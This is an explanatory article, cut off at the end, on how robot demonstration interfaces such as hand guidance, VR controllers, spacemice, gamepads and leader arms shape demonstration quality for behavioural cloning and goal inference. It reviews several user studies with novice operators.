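# Demonstration quality when people record robot demonstrations through unfamiliar interfaces

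## What a robot demonstration records

In learning from demonstration, a person teaches a robot by performing a task through it, and a program learns from the recording. The teacher does not have to write code for each movement. The method now supplies much of the training data for robot arms. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys public collections, one of which holds a million recordings and nearly 3,000 hours of robot time.

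A demonstration is one recorded attempt at a task, and the operator is the person who gives it. Operators usually either push the robot's arm through the movement (kinesthetic teaching) or drive it with a controller, a tracked hand or a second arm (teleoperation). The interface is the device together with its control mapping and the operator's view of the scene. A novice is an operator who is new to the interface, even if she has years of experience doing the task by hand. Her recording reflects what she intended, what the interface let her do and the mistakes she made using it, and nothing in the file distinguishes them.

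### From intention to file

Suppose an operator is using a virtual-reality (VR) controller to make a robot place a mug upright in a cardboard box. She looks at the mug, decides that the gripper should go forward and a little down, and moves her hand. Software turns the change in the controller's position into a target pose (position and orientation) for the gripper. An inverse kinematics routine computes joint angles that would put the gripper there, and motor controllers drive the joints toward them. She sees the result and corrects it. The loop repeats many times a second until the mug is in the box.

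At each step the recorder stores an observation and an action. The observation comes from the robot's sensors and includes camera images, joint angles, the gripper's opening, and in some datasets force, touch or sound. The action is the command for the next moment. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALOHA, a two-armed system that records 50 times a second with four cameras. At that rate a twenty-second attempt at the mug task yields 1,000 observation-action pairs.

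Designers have to choose which signal to record as the action. In ALOHA, the operator moves a small leader arm, and a larger follower arm copies its joint angles. The follower's joint angles are recorded as the observation and the leader's as the action, because the difference between them determines how hard the follower pushes. When the follower lowers a mug into a box, it stops once the mug touches the bottom, but the leader moves slightly further and the follower's motors push harder as the difference grows. A file with only the follower's positions would not record that force. *U-ARM* (2025) describes a more common arrangement, in which the device is used only for control and the data come from the robot.

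Kinesthetic teaching needs an extra step, since nobody sends the motors commands while a person is moving the arm. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, record the gripper's poses, put the objects back and have the robot replay the movement. At moment $t$ of the replay the action is

$$a_t = p_t^{\text{demo}} - p_t,$$

the recorded pose minus the pose the robot is in now. The replay also gives camera images without the operator's hand in them. It works well in free space. Against a surface it can fail, because a pose contains no information about how hard the person was pressing.

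The file does not record the operator's intention behind the motion. The operator may have cared a lot about keeping the mug upright, or may have briefly lost track of which way was left, but a learner has only the motion to learn from. A few projects store more. Ye and colleagues describe GazeAct, which also records where the operator looked on the robot's camera display.

### The devices

In kinesthetic teaching, the operator guides the robot's arm through the task by hand while its motors cancel its weight. She can feel joint limits and contact through the arm, but she also has to move heavy hardware. In *Characterizing Input Methods for Human-to-robot Demonstrations*, Praveena, Subramani and colleagues (2019) warn that stopping to change grip leaves irrelevant pauses in the data.

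In a leader and follower setup, the demonstrator moves a replica of the robot's arm, and the robot copies it joint by joint. Because the joints match, her movements stay within what the robot can do, but a replica usually works with only one kind of robot.

A VR controller tracks how the hand moves in space. In Li and colleagues' set-up, the operator holds down a button to make the gripper follow her hand. She releases it to return her hand to a comfortable position without moving the gripper, much as one lifts a computer mouse at the edge of a desk.

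A spacemouse is a knob on a sprung base, originally made for computer-aided design. Pushing or twisting the knob sets the gripper's velocity, so a harder push gives a faster motion and letting go stops the robot. Smith and Kennedy (2024), in *Towards Accessible Robot Control*, use it with two mappings. In one, every command is relative to the robot's base, while in the other, rotations are relative to the gripper's current orientation. Because the mapping can vary, two laboratories using the same device may be offering different interfaces.

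A gamepad also steers the robot with sticks and buttons. *Ark* (2025), a paper on a software framework for robot learning, lists matching controller inputs to the robot's dimensions of movement as a difficulty of teleoperation. A thumbstick has two axes and a gripper pose has six dimensions, so the operator must switch between sticks or modes.

With hand tracking, cameras estimate the pose of the operator's bare hand and software maps it onto the robot. The estimates are less accurate when fingers hide one another or move fast. With a hand-held gripper, the operator records without the robot, using a gripper-shaped tool with a camera on it, and software later converts the tool's path into robot commands. *RoboCopilot* (2025) notes that these recordings don't account for the robot's kinematic limits. The operator can therefore move the tool where the robot's arm cannot follow.

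### What the interface adds and removes

Li and colleagues have a compact notation for all this. Let $s$ be the state of the scene and $a$ an action. Let $\pi_{\mathcal H}$ be the operator's own policy, roughly what she would do in each state if she could act as the robot directly. The recorded data then follow

$$(s,a) \sim \phi_x(\pi_{\mathcal H}(s), \rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the dynamics of the environment (how the scene responds to an action), $x$ names the interface, and $\phi_x$ is the change that the interface makes to the operator's policy on its way into the file.

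The function can add movement that the operator didn't intend. Joystick-style controls make straight lines easy, so straight segments appear in the data. With a VR controller, the data includes pauses while the operator moves their hand back. *UniBiDex* (2026) describes a worse case. Because human and robot arms bend differently, some hand poses have no valid set of robot joint angles, and the robot then receives unintended commands that exceed its joint limits.

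The interface can also remove part of what the operator feels or does. Joysticks and ordinary VR controllers send no force back to the hand. In the robot-hand systems that *DexterityGen* (2025) discusses, operators control force only through position error, by commanding the fingers to a place they cannot reach, so a deliberately light hold on the mug's handle is hard to transmit. Some of this loss is useful; Zhao and colleagues note that the weight of their leader arm damps small vibrations of the hand.

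The subscript on $\phi$ identifies only the device, but a novice's first and fiftieth recordings through the same device can look quite different, so either $\pi_{\mathcal H}$ has to account for that change or $\phi$ needs a second subscript. The function also generally has no inverse. If a mug travels high over the rim of the box, the cause may be a careful operator or an awkward knob.

### Two uses of the same recording

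Behavioural cloning trains a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions, to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded situation. Zhao and colleagues call it one of the simplest imitation methods, a form of supervised learning with observations as inputs and actions as the correct answers. The calculation does not include a goal. The method's known weakness is that errors compound, because a small error puts the robot in a situation that the recordings do not cover, where its next action is likely to be worse.

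Goal inference uses the same file as evidence of what the operator wanted. It usually produces a reward function $r$, which assigns a score to each trajectory $\xi$ (a complete movement). The robot can then search for a high-scoring trajectory, possibly one that no operator demonstrated.

That requires an assumption about how wants produce behaviour, and the standard one is the Boltzmann-rational model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it for a demonstration $\xi_D$ as

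$$P(\xi_D \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_D))}{\sum_{\xi \in \Xi} \exp(\beta\, r(\xi))}.$$

Movements with a higher reward are exponentially more likely. The sum runs over everything the operator could have shown, which *I Know What You Meant* (2020) calls the choice set. The number $\beta$ expresses how reliably she picks the best option. At zero she chooses at random, and in the limit as $\beta$ grows she always chooses the best. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reward given the demonstration is proportional to $P(\xi_D \mid r)$ times the reward's prior probability.

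Suppose an operator wants speed but finds diagonals hard with a spacemouse, so they move the mug along one axis at a time. The mug goes straight up, across, and straight down, passing far above the rim. The learner compares two candidate rewards. The "speed" reward scores the direct path 2 and the high path 0, and the "clearance" reward reverses those scores. If these are the only two paths and $\beta$ is 1, someone who wants speed takes the high path with probability $1/(1+e^2)$, about 0.12, and someone who wants clearance takes it with probability 0.88. If both rewards start out equally likely, the learner assigns 88% probability to clearance after one recording. Three recordings, if the learner treats them as independent, raise the odds in favor of clearance to $e^6$, about 400 to 1.

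For behavioural cloning, the same detour is nearly harmless. The policy lifts the mug, carries it across and lowers it into the box, which takes a few seconds longer than a direct path. The inferred reward causes problems later, when someone puts the box under a low shelf and the robot avoids a good direct path to keep a clearance nobody asked for. Setting $\beta$ to 0.25 helps only a little. One recording then gives a 62% probability that the person wants clearance, and three give 82%. The probability rises more slowly with a lower $\beta$, but it still rises with repeated recordings, because the device causes the detour systematically and the model accounts only for random error.

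A pause has the opposite effect. If the VR operator stops above the box for two seconds to reset her hand, a reward that scores only the mug's path and resting place is unchanged. But at 50 recordings a second, the cloning data contain 100 pairs in which the mug hangs over the box and the action is to stay put, and very few in which the action is to move down. A policy that uses only the current observation may never move down. Zhao and colleagues' policy predicts a sequence of actions at once, which can get it past a pause that fits inside the sequence.

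The Boltzmann model is tractable, and Jeon and colleagues derive it by assuming only that a person comes, on average, within some margin of the best reward. A wider margin means a lower $\beta$. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that noise cannot account for all the ways in which people fail to act optimally, and the mug's detour is one example. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that the model does not itself describe learning, and so pairs it with an estimate of the reward that improves over time. This suits someone who is still finding out what she wants. A novice with a spacemouse already knows what she wants, but she has the wrong internal dynamics model, which is her expectation of what the robot will do when she pushes the knob.

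### Four meanings of "good demonstration"

People who call a demonstration good may mean that the task succeeded, for example that the mug is in the box. They may instead mean that the motion was efficient (short, quick and smooth), or that the demonstrator took similar actions in similar situations across repetitions (low action variance, or high action consistency). Or they may mean that a viewer can tell from the recording what the goal was.

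A recording can be good in one respect and poor in another. An operator who knocks the mug against the rim of the box four times before it drops in has succeeded, but inefficiently. Ten demonstrations that all grasp the handle from the left are consistent, but they don't help with a mug whose handle points right. Praveena and colleagues separate meaningful variance, which shows how a task may change from one execution to the next, from extraneous variance such as false starts and mistakes. They also point out that some learning methods make use of failed demonstrations. A failed attempt can still make the goal obvious, as when the mug slips from the gripper just above the box.

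Efficiency and readability can conflict. If two boxes are side by side, the shortest path to the left one may at first look much like the path to the right one. A wide swing to the left reveals the goal early but takes longer. Smith and Kennedy cite mathematical work by Dragan and others on this conflict between motion that reveals its goal and motion that an observer who knows the goal would expect.

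Behavioural cloning depends most on success and agreement, while goal inference depends most on readability. Wasted motion hurts both, because a cloned policy repeats it and the Boltzmann model treats it as evidence that the operator liked it.

### Why skill with the hands does not carry over

Most adults can put a mug in a box without thinking about it. *The Missing Touch* (Kota, Reardon and Colgate, 2026) describes how regular such movements are: the hand speeds up and slows down smoothly, reaches the handle without overshooting, and grips just hard enough to prevent a slip. Much of that control relies on touch sensed across the fingertip. The paper compares teleoperation without this sense to working with anaesthetised fingers, when people squeeze too hard, drop things and rely on sight instead. Force feedback only partly replaces this sense, because the operator feels a push but not where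 on the finger the contact is.

The control mapping is a separate obstacle. Yang, Cowan and Haith (2021), in *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control*, distinguish several ways people cope when their movements stop having the usual effect. They can adapt by recalibrating their existing control, but this corrects only limited distortions. They can re-aim, deliberately moving toward a false target to get the right result, which is slow and takes thought. Or they can build a new controller from scratch, which the field calls de novo learning. *Distinct learning, retention, and generalization patterns in de novo learning* makes the same distinction between modifying a control policy and establishing a new one.

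Using a VR controller that doubles every hand movement probably takes little more than recalibration. With a spacemouse, an operator has to learn a new way of controlling movement, because she holds a mug still over a box by letting go of the knob rather than by keeping her hand in place. If she stands facing the robot and her commands refer to its base, left and right are also reversed, as are toward and away. She can work out each move in her head, but not while the mug is sliding. These parallels are an inference, since the participants in Yang and colleagues' study steered a cursor on a screen, not a robot arm.

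Controllers that add each input to the robot's current position create another difficulty because they lack a fixed spatial reference, according to *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026). A person reaching for a mug knows where her hand is relative to her body, but a displacement of the controller doesn't correspond to a fixed position relative to the robot's base. The operator therefore has to judge position and scale by eye while still learning which way to push.

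## Guiding the arm by hand or operating it remotely

Guiding the robot's arm by hand avoids much of what makes a spacemouse hard for a novice, because she can put the gripper where she wants it without working out which push produces which movement. People who try both usually say hand guidance is easier and finish sooner with it, but the resulting recordings don't necessarily train better policies. Researchers have judged interfaces by whether operators complete the task live, whether the robot can replay the recording, and whether a policy trained on the recordings works, and the rankings sometimes differ.

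### Policies trained on each interface's recordings

Li and colleagues compared kinesthetic teaching, a VR controller and a spacemouse, and also compared the policies trained on the resulting demonstrations. They used a seven-jointed Franka Panda arm and three tabletop tasks. In the drawer task, the robot grasps a knob and pulls the drawer straight out. In the glass task, it picks up a glass, turns it upside down and sets it down elsewhere, which takes the arm close to its joint limits. In the sanitizer task, it presses hard on the top of a bottle until liquid comes out.

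One person, who had used none of the interfaces before, recorded all the training data. After practising equally with each interface, this demonstrator recorded 100 demonstrations with each interface for each task, 900 in all. To keep conditions similar, the demonstrator switched interfaces after every ten recordings and marked the objects' starting positions.

Li and colleagues then trained a diffusion policy on each set. A diffusion policy is a kind of behavioural cloning in which the network starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a sequence of actions is left. The policy received images from two cameras and the arm's position readings, predicted 16 actions, and executed eight of them before taking new observations. They tested each policy in 20 trials, half of them from conditions outside the range of the training data.

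Kinesthetic recordings produced the best policies for the drawer and the glass, with a large margin on the drawer. For the sanitizer, they produced worse policies than the teleoperated recordings. The kinesthetic data for the drawer and the glass also had lower action variance (a later section gives the formula) than the VR and spacemouse recordings, which covered more situations. The joint limits leave few ways to complete the turn with the glass, and the demonstrator's hand-guided paths were nearly identical.

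Whether novices would produce the same ranking is unknown. Li and colleagues also ran a user study with 12 students of computer science or engineering, six of whom called themselves experts in training robot policies. Each student practised until confident, then gave five successful demonstrations per interface, spread over two tasks. But Li and colleagues trained no policies on these recordings, and they dropped the six non-experts from the data-quality analysis because their recordings were too noisy and differed too much from person to person. Even among the experts, the teleoperated paths for the glass varied widely, which they take as a sign that people struggled with that task.

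### Why hand guidance failed on the forceful task

The problem arises during replay, when each action is the recorded pose minus the robot's current pose. Li and colleagues' controller acts like a spring between the gripper and its target, so when the robot is in contact with a surface, the size of that difference determines how hard it pushes.

Suppose the pump on the bottle travels two centimetres and resists with a steady 10 newtons, and the controller pushes with 5 newtons for every centimetre of commanded movement. The demonstrator presses the pump all the way down, so the last recorded pose is two centimetres below the pump's resting height. On replay, the gripper touches the pump and is commanded to move two centimetres down. The controller then pushes with 10 newtons, which only balances the pump's resistance, so the pump doesn't move and no liquid comes out.

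The principled remedy is to record the force during the demonstration and reproduce it, but Li and colleagues had no force sensor. When a first replay failed, they measured how far the robot had fallen short and added that error to the commands of a second replay:

$$a_t^1 = p_t^{\text{demo}} - p_t^1 + \lambda\,(p_{t+1}^{\text{demo}} - p_{t+1}^0).$$

The superscripts 0 and 1 mark the first and second replay. The difference $p_t^{\text{demo}} - p_t^1$ is the ordinary action, the bracket holds the shortfall from the first replay, and $\lambda$ sets how much of it to add. (The paper prints $p_{t+1}^1$ where $p_t^1$ stands here. The robot hasn't reached that pose when it has to act, so this is presumably a slip.)

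With $\lambda = 1$, the command at the top of the pump becomes four centimetres, which pushes the pump down with 20 newtons. At the bottom, the ordinary action is zero, and the leftover two centimetres hold the pump there with 10 newtons. The robot has completed the task and has a full set of actions to store.

These actions still made poor training data. Li and colleagues found them very jerky and badly aligned with the path. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that the correction is timed to the first replay. If the gripper reaches the pump slightly later in the second replay, the extra push starts while the gripper is still in the air. A policy that receives only images and arm positions is then trained on nearly identical situations paired with very different actions. The second replay also doubles the replay time.

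An operator using VR or a spacemouse doesn't have this problem, because her commands are the recorded actions. If the pump doesn't move, she pushes further, and the recording includes that extra push.

A force sensor doesn't necessarily solve the problems of hand guidance either, since it may also pick up the force of the operator's hands. In *A System for Imitation Learning of Contact-Rich Bimanual Manipulation Policies*, Stepputtis, Bandari and colleagues (2022) had two arms fit a bracket onto four pegs, with force sensors between each arm and its gripper. Eight people demonstrated the task, either by moving the bracket and arms by hand or by steering the bracket with a spacemouse. In the hand-guided recordings, the sensors measured the person's pushing mixed with the contact between bracket and pegs, so the learner couldn't use those readings. In the spacemouse recordings, they measured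 only contact with the pegs and the pull of one arm against the other.

By most other measures, the hand-guided demonstrations looked better. They averaged 14 seconds, compared with 44 for the spacemouse, and the bracket's position varied less just before insertion. Participants also rated the workload lower, at about 31 out of 100 compared with 59. The trained policies showed little of this advantage. When the bracket always started in the same place, policies from both interfaces succeeded in all 30 trials. When starting positions varied in both training and testing, and the policies had no force readings, the success rate was 73% for hand guidance and 70% for the spacemouse. Adding force readings raised the spacemouse policy's success rate to 90%.

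Stepputtis and colleagues used a probabilistic learner that estimates from its sensors how far the task has progressed, so it could readily use force readings. A behavioural-cloning policy they trained for comparison failed all 30 attempts. The 20-point gain therefore shows how much force data can help a suitable learner, and a cloned policy might gain less.

### Mixing hand-guided and VR recordings

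Since kinesthetic data were consistent and VR data were varied, Li and colleagues combined a small amount of kinesthetic data with a larger amount of VR data for the drawer and the glass. They left out the sanitizer because its kinesthetic recordings were bad. The combined sets covered more situations than any single-interface set. For the glass, they were also slightly more consistent than VR data alone.

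The best policies trained on mixed data beat the single-interface baselines by 20% on average, but the margin over pure kinesthetic data on the glass was much smaller. A policy trained on 100 mixed demonstrations succeeded in 15 of 20 trials (75%), while the best policy trained on 100 kinesthetic demonstrations succeeded in 14 of 20 (70%). The standard error of a 70% success rate over 20 trials is about 10 points, so this five-point difference is too small to show which policy is better.

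On the glass task, a dataset made up mostly of VR recordings did at least as well as one made up entirely of kinesthetic recordings. This is useful because guiding the arm by hand is tiring and requires a replay for every recording. Li and colleagues leave the best ratio of the two for later work, and all the training data again came from one practised person. A novice's VR recordings might lower the quality of the dataset more than they add useful variety.

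### What happens when the robot replays a newcomer's recording

In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) worked with people closer to novices. Of their eight participants, five had no experience of kinesthetic teaching and seven had never steered a robot by hand gestures. They compared both methods with joystick control, using a gamepad. For gestures, a sensor tracked the bare hand, and the robot followed it while the hand stayed closed.

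The tasks used a standard electronic board. In peg picking, the robot takes a peg and drops it in a bowl. In probe measurement, it picks up a probe, touches a measurement point with it, and drops it in the bowl. In cable wrapping, it winds a cable at least twice around a fixture. Each task had two or three variants, such as one with a door blocking the measurement point. Participants first did the tasks with one of their own hands, to learn what a single robot arm would have to do.

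Vanc and colleagues collected 168 demonstrations, one for each combination of eight people, three interfaces and seven variants. The robot replayed each demonstration at least three times, except for roughly 4% that looked likely to damage the board or the robot. It replayed those once, and the researchers counted them as failures. The robot performed more than 600 replays in total.

| Task | Measure | Hand guidance | Joystick | Hand gestures |
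|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg picking | Replay success | 88.0% | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| | Mean duration | 17.4 s | 26.1 s | 38.2 s |
| Probe measurement | Replay success | 83.0% | 80.3% | 72.2% |
| | Mean duration | 19.5 s | 39.2 s | 41.6 s |
| Cable wrapping | Replay success | 58.1% | 53.1% | 48.8% |
| | Mean duration | 24.0 s | 65.3 s | 74.8 s |

The joystick did best on the easy task, where the gripper mostly moves sideways and straight down. Hand guidance narrowly had the highest success rate on the two harder tasks. With eight people and two variants, each interface had 16 recordings of cable wrapping, so a single recording that always fails lowers the success rate by about six points, while the gap between hand guidance and the joystick is five. For the probe, each interface had 24 recordings, so one such recording lowers the rate by about four points, and the gap is under three.

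The differences in time were much larger. A joystick demonstration took twice as long as a hand-guided one for the probe and nearly three times as long for the cable. Participants said they had to think about which button to press, because the joystick made them split a movement into separate shifts and turns. Hand gestures were more variable, especially when people tried to turn the gripper precisely, and the tracking sometimes lost the hand.

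Replays usually failed because the operator mishandled the objects, rather than because she misunderstood the task. The peg slipped, the probe missed its point, the cable didn't go all the way round, or the operator left out the last placement. A learner that treats the final state of a recording as the operator's goal would wrongly infer from a missed probe that she wanted to touch the board next to the measurement point.

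These figures also suggest that the force problem is less serious in some contact tasks. Touching a point with a probe and dragging a cable around a fixture both involve contact, yet hand-guided recordings of them replayed at least as well as the others. The contact in those tasks is presumably lighter than in pressing a stiff pump, so following the recorded path is nearly enough. Vanc and colleagues do report a different weakness of hand guidance. The operator has to keep track of the whole arm but may be watching only the gripper, so she can push the arm into a posture that completes the present movement but leaves it badly placed for the next.

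All eight participants called hand guidance the easiest method, but only five would choose it for future use, and two preferred gestures. The joystick took the least physical effort. Vanc and colleagues trained no policies, so their success rates measure whether a recording works again under the same conditions.

Dall'Alba and Boriero (2025) favor the gamepad in *Towards an intuitive industrial teaching interface for collaborative robots*. When 20 people programmed assembly tasks, gamepad demonstrations had shorter trajectories, fewer waypoints and lower forces against the environment than hand-guided ones, but took longer to make. A person's build and strength also made less difference with the gamepad, which matters when operators vary physically. This fits with the joystick's success at peg picking, because pushing a stick moves the arm in a straight line and the operator doesn't have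 to drag its weight. Whether the gamepad demonstrations are better also depends on the definition of quality. Short, gentle paths are efficient, but these results don't show that they would train a better policy or reveal more about what the operator wanted.

### Fast movements

All the tasks so far allow the operator to slow down, stop and correct. In *Static Is Not Enough*, Zhou, Hou and Baraka (2026) compared tasks that allow this with tasks that don't. They had 25 people control a Franka Panda arm with a VR controller and then with a spacemouse. Two tasks were static, meaning that people could do them in separate, slow steps. The other two were dynamic and required the robot to flip an object in a pan, or pull a sheet of paper from under a bottle without moving the bottle, in one continuous motion. Participants had a minute to explore each task and up to five attempts, stopping at their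 first success.

| Task | VR controller | Spacemouse |
|---|---|---|
| First static task | 94.0% | 84.0% |
| Second static task | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 31.2% | 0% |
| Pulling paper from under a bottle | 50.9% | 33.3% |

These are success rates. The differences were statistically significant on both dynamic tasks but not on the static ones. VR was faster on all four tasks.

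The flip shows how the control mapping can rule out a movement altogether. At every control step, Zhou and colleagues' VR software multiplies the distance the hand has moved since the last step by a constant and sends the result to the robot:

$$a_t^{\text{pos}} = \alpha\,(P_t^{\text{hand}} - P_{t-1}^{\text{hand}}).$$

The gripper's rotation likewise follows that of the hand. A flick of the wrist is a large movement in a few steps, so the robot receives it as a sharp, fast command. A spacemouse sends a smoothed velocity, which turns the same flick into even motion, and the object stays in the pan. In the previous section's terms, no spacemouse operator in this study had a flip in their choice set. A goal-inference method that ignored this might treat 25 slow, unsuccessful tilts of the pan as evidence that nobody wanted to flip the object.

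Users failed the paper task for different reasons with each device. VR users often pulled the paper out but moved so fast that they triggered the robot's speed limit. Spacemouse users often steered the arm too close to itself and triggered its collision protection before they reached the paper.

Everyone used VR first, an order Zhou and colleagues chose for safety after a pilot. They warn that fatigue may have hurt the spacemouse results, but the order could equally have helped them, since participants had already tried every task once. Neither effect seems large enough to explain a score of zero. Two other limitations matter more for anyone collecting data. People who couldn't stack three cubes within three minutes had to leave, so the 25 participants exclude the weakest beginners. Zhou and colleagues also logged no trajectories, so they base their claim that VR demonstrations are higher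 quality on success, speed and the participants' ratings.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 92% of participants preferred VR and rated its workload well below the spacemouse's, but most of Li and colleagues' participants found VR more mentally demanding and frustrating than the other two interfaces. The difference may come from rotation. To turn a glass upside down, Li's participants had to repeatedly release the button, reset their wrist and grip again. Experience may also have played a part, since 19 of Zhou's 25 participants described their gaming experience as moderate or extensive. Nobody has tested either explanation, so a laboratory should try its own VR mapping on its own task before relying on either result.

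### Leader arms and shared control

None of the three studies that tested novices included a leader arm, but other work suggests it is worth considering for precise tasks. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* had operators correct the same partly trained policy as it ran, using a leader arm, a VR controller or a keyboard (which stood in for spacemouse-style control), and then fine-tuned the policy separately on each set of corrections. Corrections through the leader arm produced the best policies and took the least time to collect. The advantage was greater in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which needs precision, than in sorting cubes. The leader arm was the researchers' own proposal, and the data were corrections, so the result may not carry over to demonstrations recorded from scratch. For tasks that need two arms, Ye and colleagues recommend leader arms because they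 keep both sides synchronized.

*KUKAloha* (2026) compares interfaces on a construction robot, where mistakes are expensive. Control through virtual or augmented reality succeeded in 35% of trials and ended in a collision in 55%. A plain leader arm succeeded in 60% and took 78 seconds on average. The teach pendant, the handheld control box of industrial robots, succeeded in 85% with no collisions but took 259 seconds. The operator moves the robot in small, exact steps, which is safe but too slow for collecting many demonstrations.

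The designers then had perception software align the arm automatically while the person did the rest with the leader arm. Success rose to 80%, and the time fell to 44 seconds. This is almost entirely an improvement for behavioural cloning, but it creates a problem for goal inference because part of each recording now comes from the alignment software. If a learning algorithm treats the whole path as the operator's, it will interpret patterns in the software's movements as her preferences.

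### Recording a few poses instead of the whole path

Whichever device is used, researchers must also decide how much of the movement to record. Two older studies tested recording only keyframes, which are poses that the operator marks by voice command. The software fills in the motion between them.

In *Novel Interaction Strategies for Learning from Teleoperation* (2012), Akgun, Subramanian and Thomaz first compared hand guidance with a pen-like haptic controller whose force feedback was switched off. Nine novices taught a two-armed PR2 robot to close a box and to scoop coffee beans from one bowl to another. Seven preferred hand guidance, and they moved more beans with it. With the controller, people kept repositioning the arm to get the task right, and the learned model tended to reproduce those extra movements.

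Twelve other people then used the controller with full-path recording and with keyframes. Keyframes shortened the distance the gripper travelled from 3.65 to 2.12 metres on average, although each demonstration took longer (72 seconds against 51) because people stopped to think and to speak the command. Keyframes didn't record hesitations and wrong turns between the marked poses. They also didn't record speed, which is why people had trouble using them to scoop beans or to slide a balanced block without toppling it. When participants could combine the two methods, they tended to mark keyframes for carrying the spoon across and to record the full path for scooping and pouring. Eleven of the 12 liked the combination best.

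Keyframes can also leave out something the operator cared about. Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues (2012), in *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching*, had 34 novices guide a humanoid robot's arm by hand. For tasks with a physical goal, such as inserting a block through a hole without touching the blocks around it, 16 people fully succeeded in teaching the skill by recording the whole path, and nine did so by marking keyframes. A common mistake with keyframes was to mark the start and the goal but no pose in between to go around an obstacle. The person had moved the arm around the obstacle without thinking about it, but the recording held only a straight line through it. Many people noticed the mistake when they saw the robot collide, and they added the missing poses in a second demonstration.

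### Collecting hundreds of demonstrations

The interface people prefer depends on how many demonstrations they need to record. In Li and colleagues' user study, participants needed less practice with kinesthetic teaching and rated it the least frustrating and least mentally demanding of three interfaces. Most also preferred it for getting a robot to do a particular task, but most said they would use teleoperation to collect data at scale. Kinesthetic teaching was the most physically demanding of the three, and replaying the demonstrations takes extra time.

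A third option is to record without the robot. In *Pixel*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a wheeled humanoid and a hand-worn gripper whose fingers and wrist camera match the robot's. Operators can record anywhere, at the speed of their own hands. Policies trained on these recordings completed an average of 82.0% of the steps toward the goal across three household-type tasks. Policies trained on teleoperated recordings averaged 78.7%, but across three other tasks, so the figures can't rank the two methods. The results do show that recordings made without the robot can train it to handle demanding tasks, at least when the same team designs the robot and the wearable gripper to fit each other.

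### Matching the interface to the task

The table gives a first choice for each kind of demand, to try in a few real recordings before committing to a large collection.

| What the task demands | Interface to try first | Grounds and doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Free motion with little turning | Hand guidance, or a gamepad if people must stay away from the robot | Hand guidance gave the best drawer policy in Li and colleagues' tests. The gamepad had the highest replay success at peg picking in Vanc and colleagues' study but took longer. |
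| Fine rotation | Hand guidance; a leader arm where one is available | Hand guidance was best on the glass and on the probe, by a very small margin on the probe. No study here compares it directly with a leader arm. |
| Strong contact force | Teleoperation, with a force sensor if the learner can use its readings | Replay loses the force of a hand-guided push. Stepputtis and colleagues gained 20 points from force readings. For light contact, hand guidance still works. |
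| Moving targets and fast motion | VR controller | Zhou and colleagues' participants could not flip an object with a spacemouse at all. They trained no policies, and none of their targets moved on its own. |
| Large-scale collection | VR controller or other teleoperation, plus some hand-guided recordings | Operators prefer it for long sessions, and mixed data matched pure kinesthetic data on the glass. One practised person made all those recordings. |

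## Preparing new operators and choosing what they see

After choosing a device, a laboratory has to decide how long people practise with it, what to tell them and what they see while they work. Many novices are still far behind experienced operators after a short practice session. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) measured that gap on a simulated version of the mug-in-box task, then tried to narrow it by changing only how the robot's hand looked on the screen.

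### Three pictures of the same hand

The operator moved a bare hand over a tracking sensor to control a five-fingered robot hand on an arm, and watched the robot hand on a flat display. In this view, the robot hand hides much of what it is about to grasp. PointHand, Yamaguchi and colleagues' interface, replaces the displayed hand with 11 small markers at its fingertips and finger joints, so an object such as a mug stays visible between them.

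One group of novices saw the ordinary hand, and another saw the 11 markers in color. A third group saw the same markers, but only the five for the thumb and index finger were in color, and the rest were gray. Colored markers brightened when they came within eight centimetres of the mug.

The researchers randomly assigned 19 novices to these groups. Each person practised for at least ten minutes and until they had succeeded 20 times. One novice had not met this requirement after 45 minutes and left the study, which left six in each group. Four experts, including the paper's first author, used only the ordinary hand. Everyone then recorded 100 attempts, for 2,200 in total.

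| | Ordinary hand | All markers colored | Thumb and index colored | Experts, ordinary hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 320 of 600 | 352 of 600 | 441 of 600 | 360 of 400 |
| Mean success rate | 53.3% | 58.7% | 73.5% | 90.0% |
| Standard deviation between people | 26.1 points | 22.7 points | 17.1 points | 7.6 points |
| Workload, out of 100 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 67.2 | 63.3 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues ran no significance tests on these data because the groups were so small. The 20-point advantage of the thumb-and-index picture over the ordinary hand has a standard error of about 13 points, estimated from the spread between people. One or two unusually able people in a group could have produced much of that advantage.

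The novices' low success rates are also partly due to a shorter time limit. Practice attempts could last 37.6 seconds but recorded ones only 18.8, so anyone who had qualified by working slowly had half as much time when recording.

Coloring the thumb and index finger helped novices succeed more often and made their movements more consistent from one attempt to the next. To measure consistency, the researchers took the standard deviation of a measurement across each person's successful attempts and divided it by the mean. For the jerkiness of the wrist's path, this ratio was 0.35 with the ordinary hand, 0.25 with the thumb and index finger colored, and 0.24 for experts. But the coloring did not make novices' paths more direct. The wrist still travelled about 2.0 metres per attempt in all three novice groups, compared with 1.55 for experts.

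Markers remove the obstruction and add a contact cue, and either could explain an advantage over the ordinary hand. Mental demand distinguishes the two marker groups better than either of these does. People who saw all the markers in color rated it 80.8 out of 100, while the thumb-and-index group rated it 55.8. Yamaguchi and colleagues think fewer colored markers gave people less to keep track of. Coloring only the thumb and index finger markers doesn't seem to have changed how people used their fingers, since the other three fingers moved more than the thumb and index finger in every group.

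### Whether the recordings trained better policies

To compare the recordings themselves, Yamaguchi and colleagues trained diffusion policies on 100 successful demonstrations per group, repeating this five times with different samples. One kind of policy received a point cloud (the scene as a set of points from a depth camera, always showing the full robot hand) and the pose of the wrist and finger joints. The other received only the positions of the 11 hand markers and two points on the mug, without the colors.

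The table gives the share of test episodes in which the policy placed the mug within 400 control steps, or 20 seconds. The paper reports some of these rates only as differences from other rates, so for those the table gives calculated values.

| Who recorded the demonstrations | Point-cloud policy | Marker policy |
|---|---|---|
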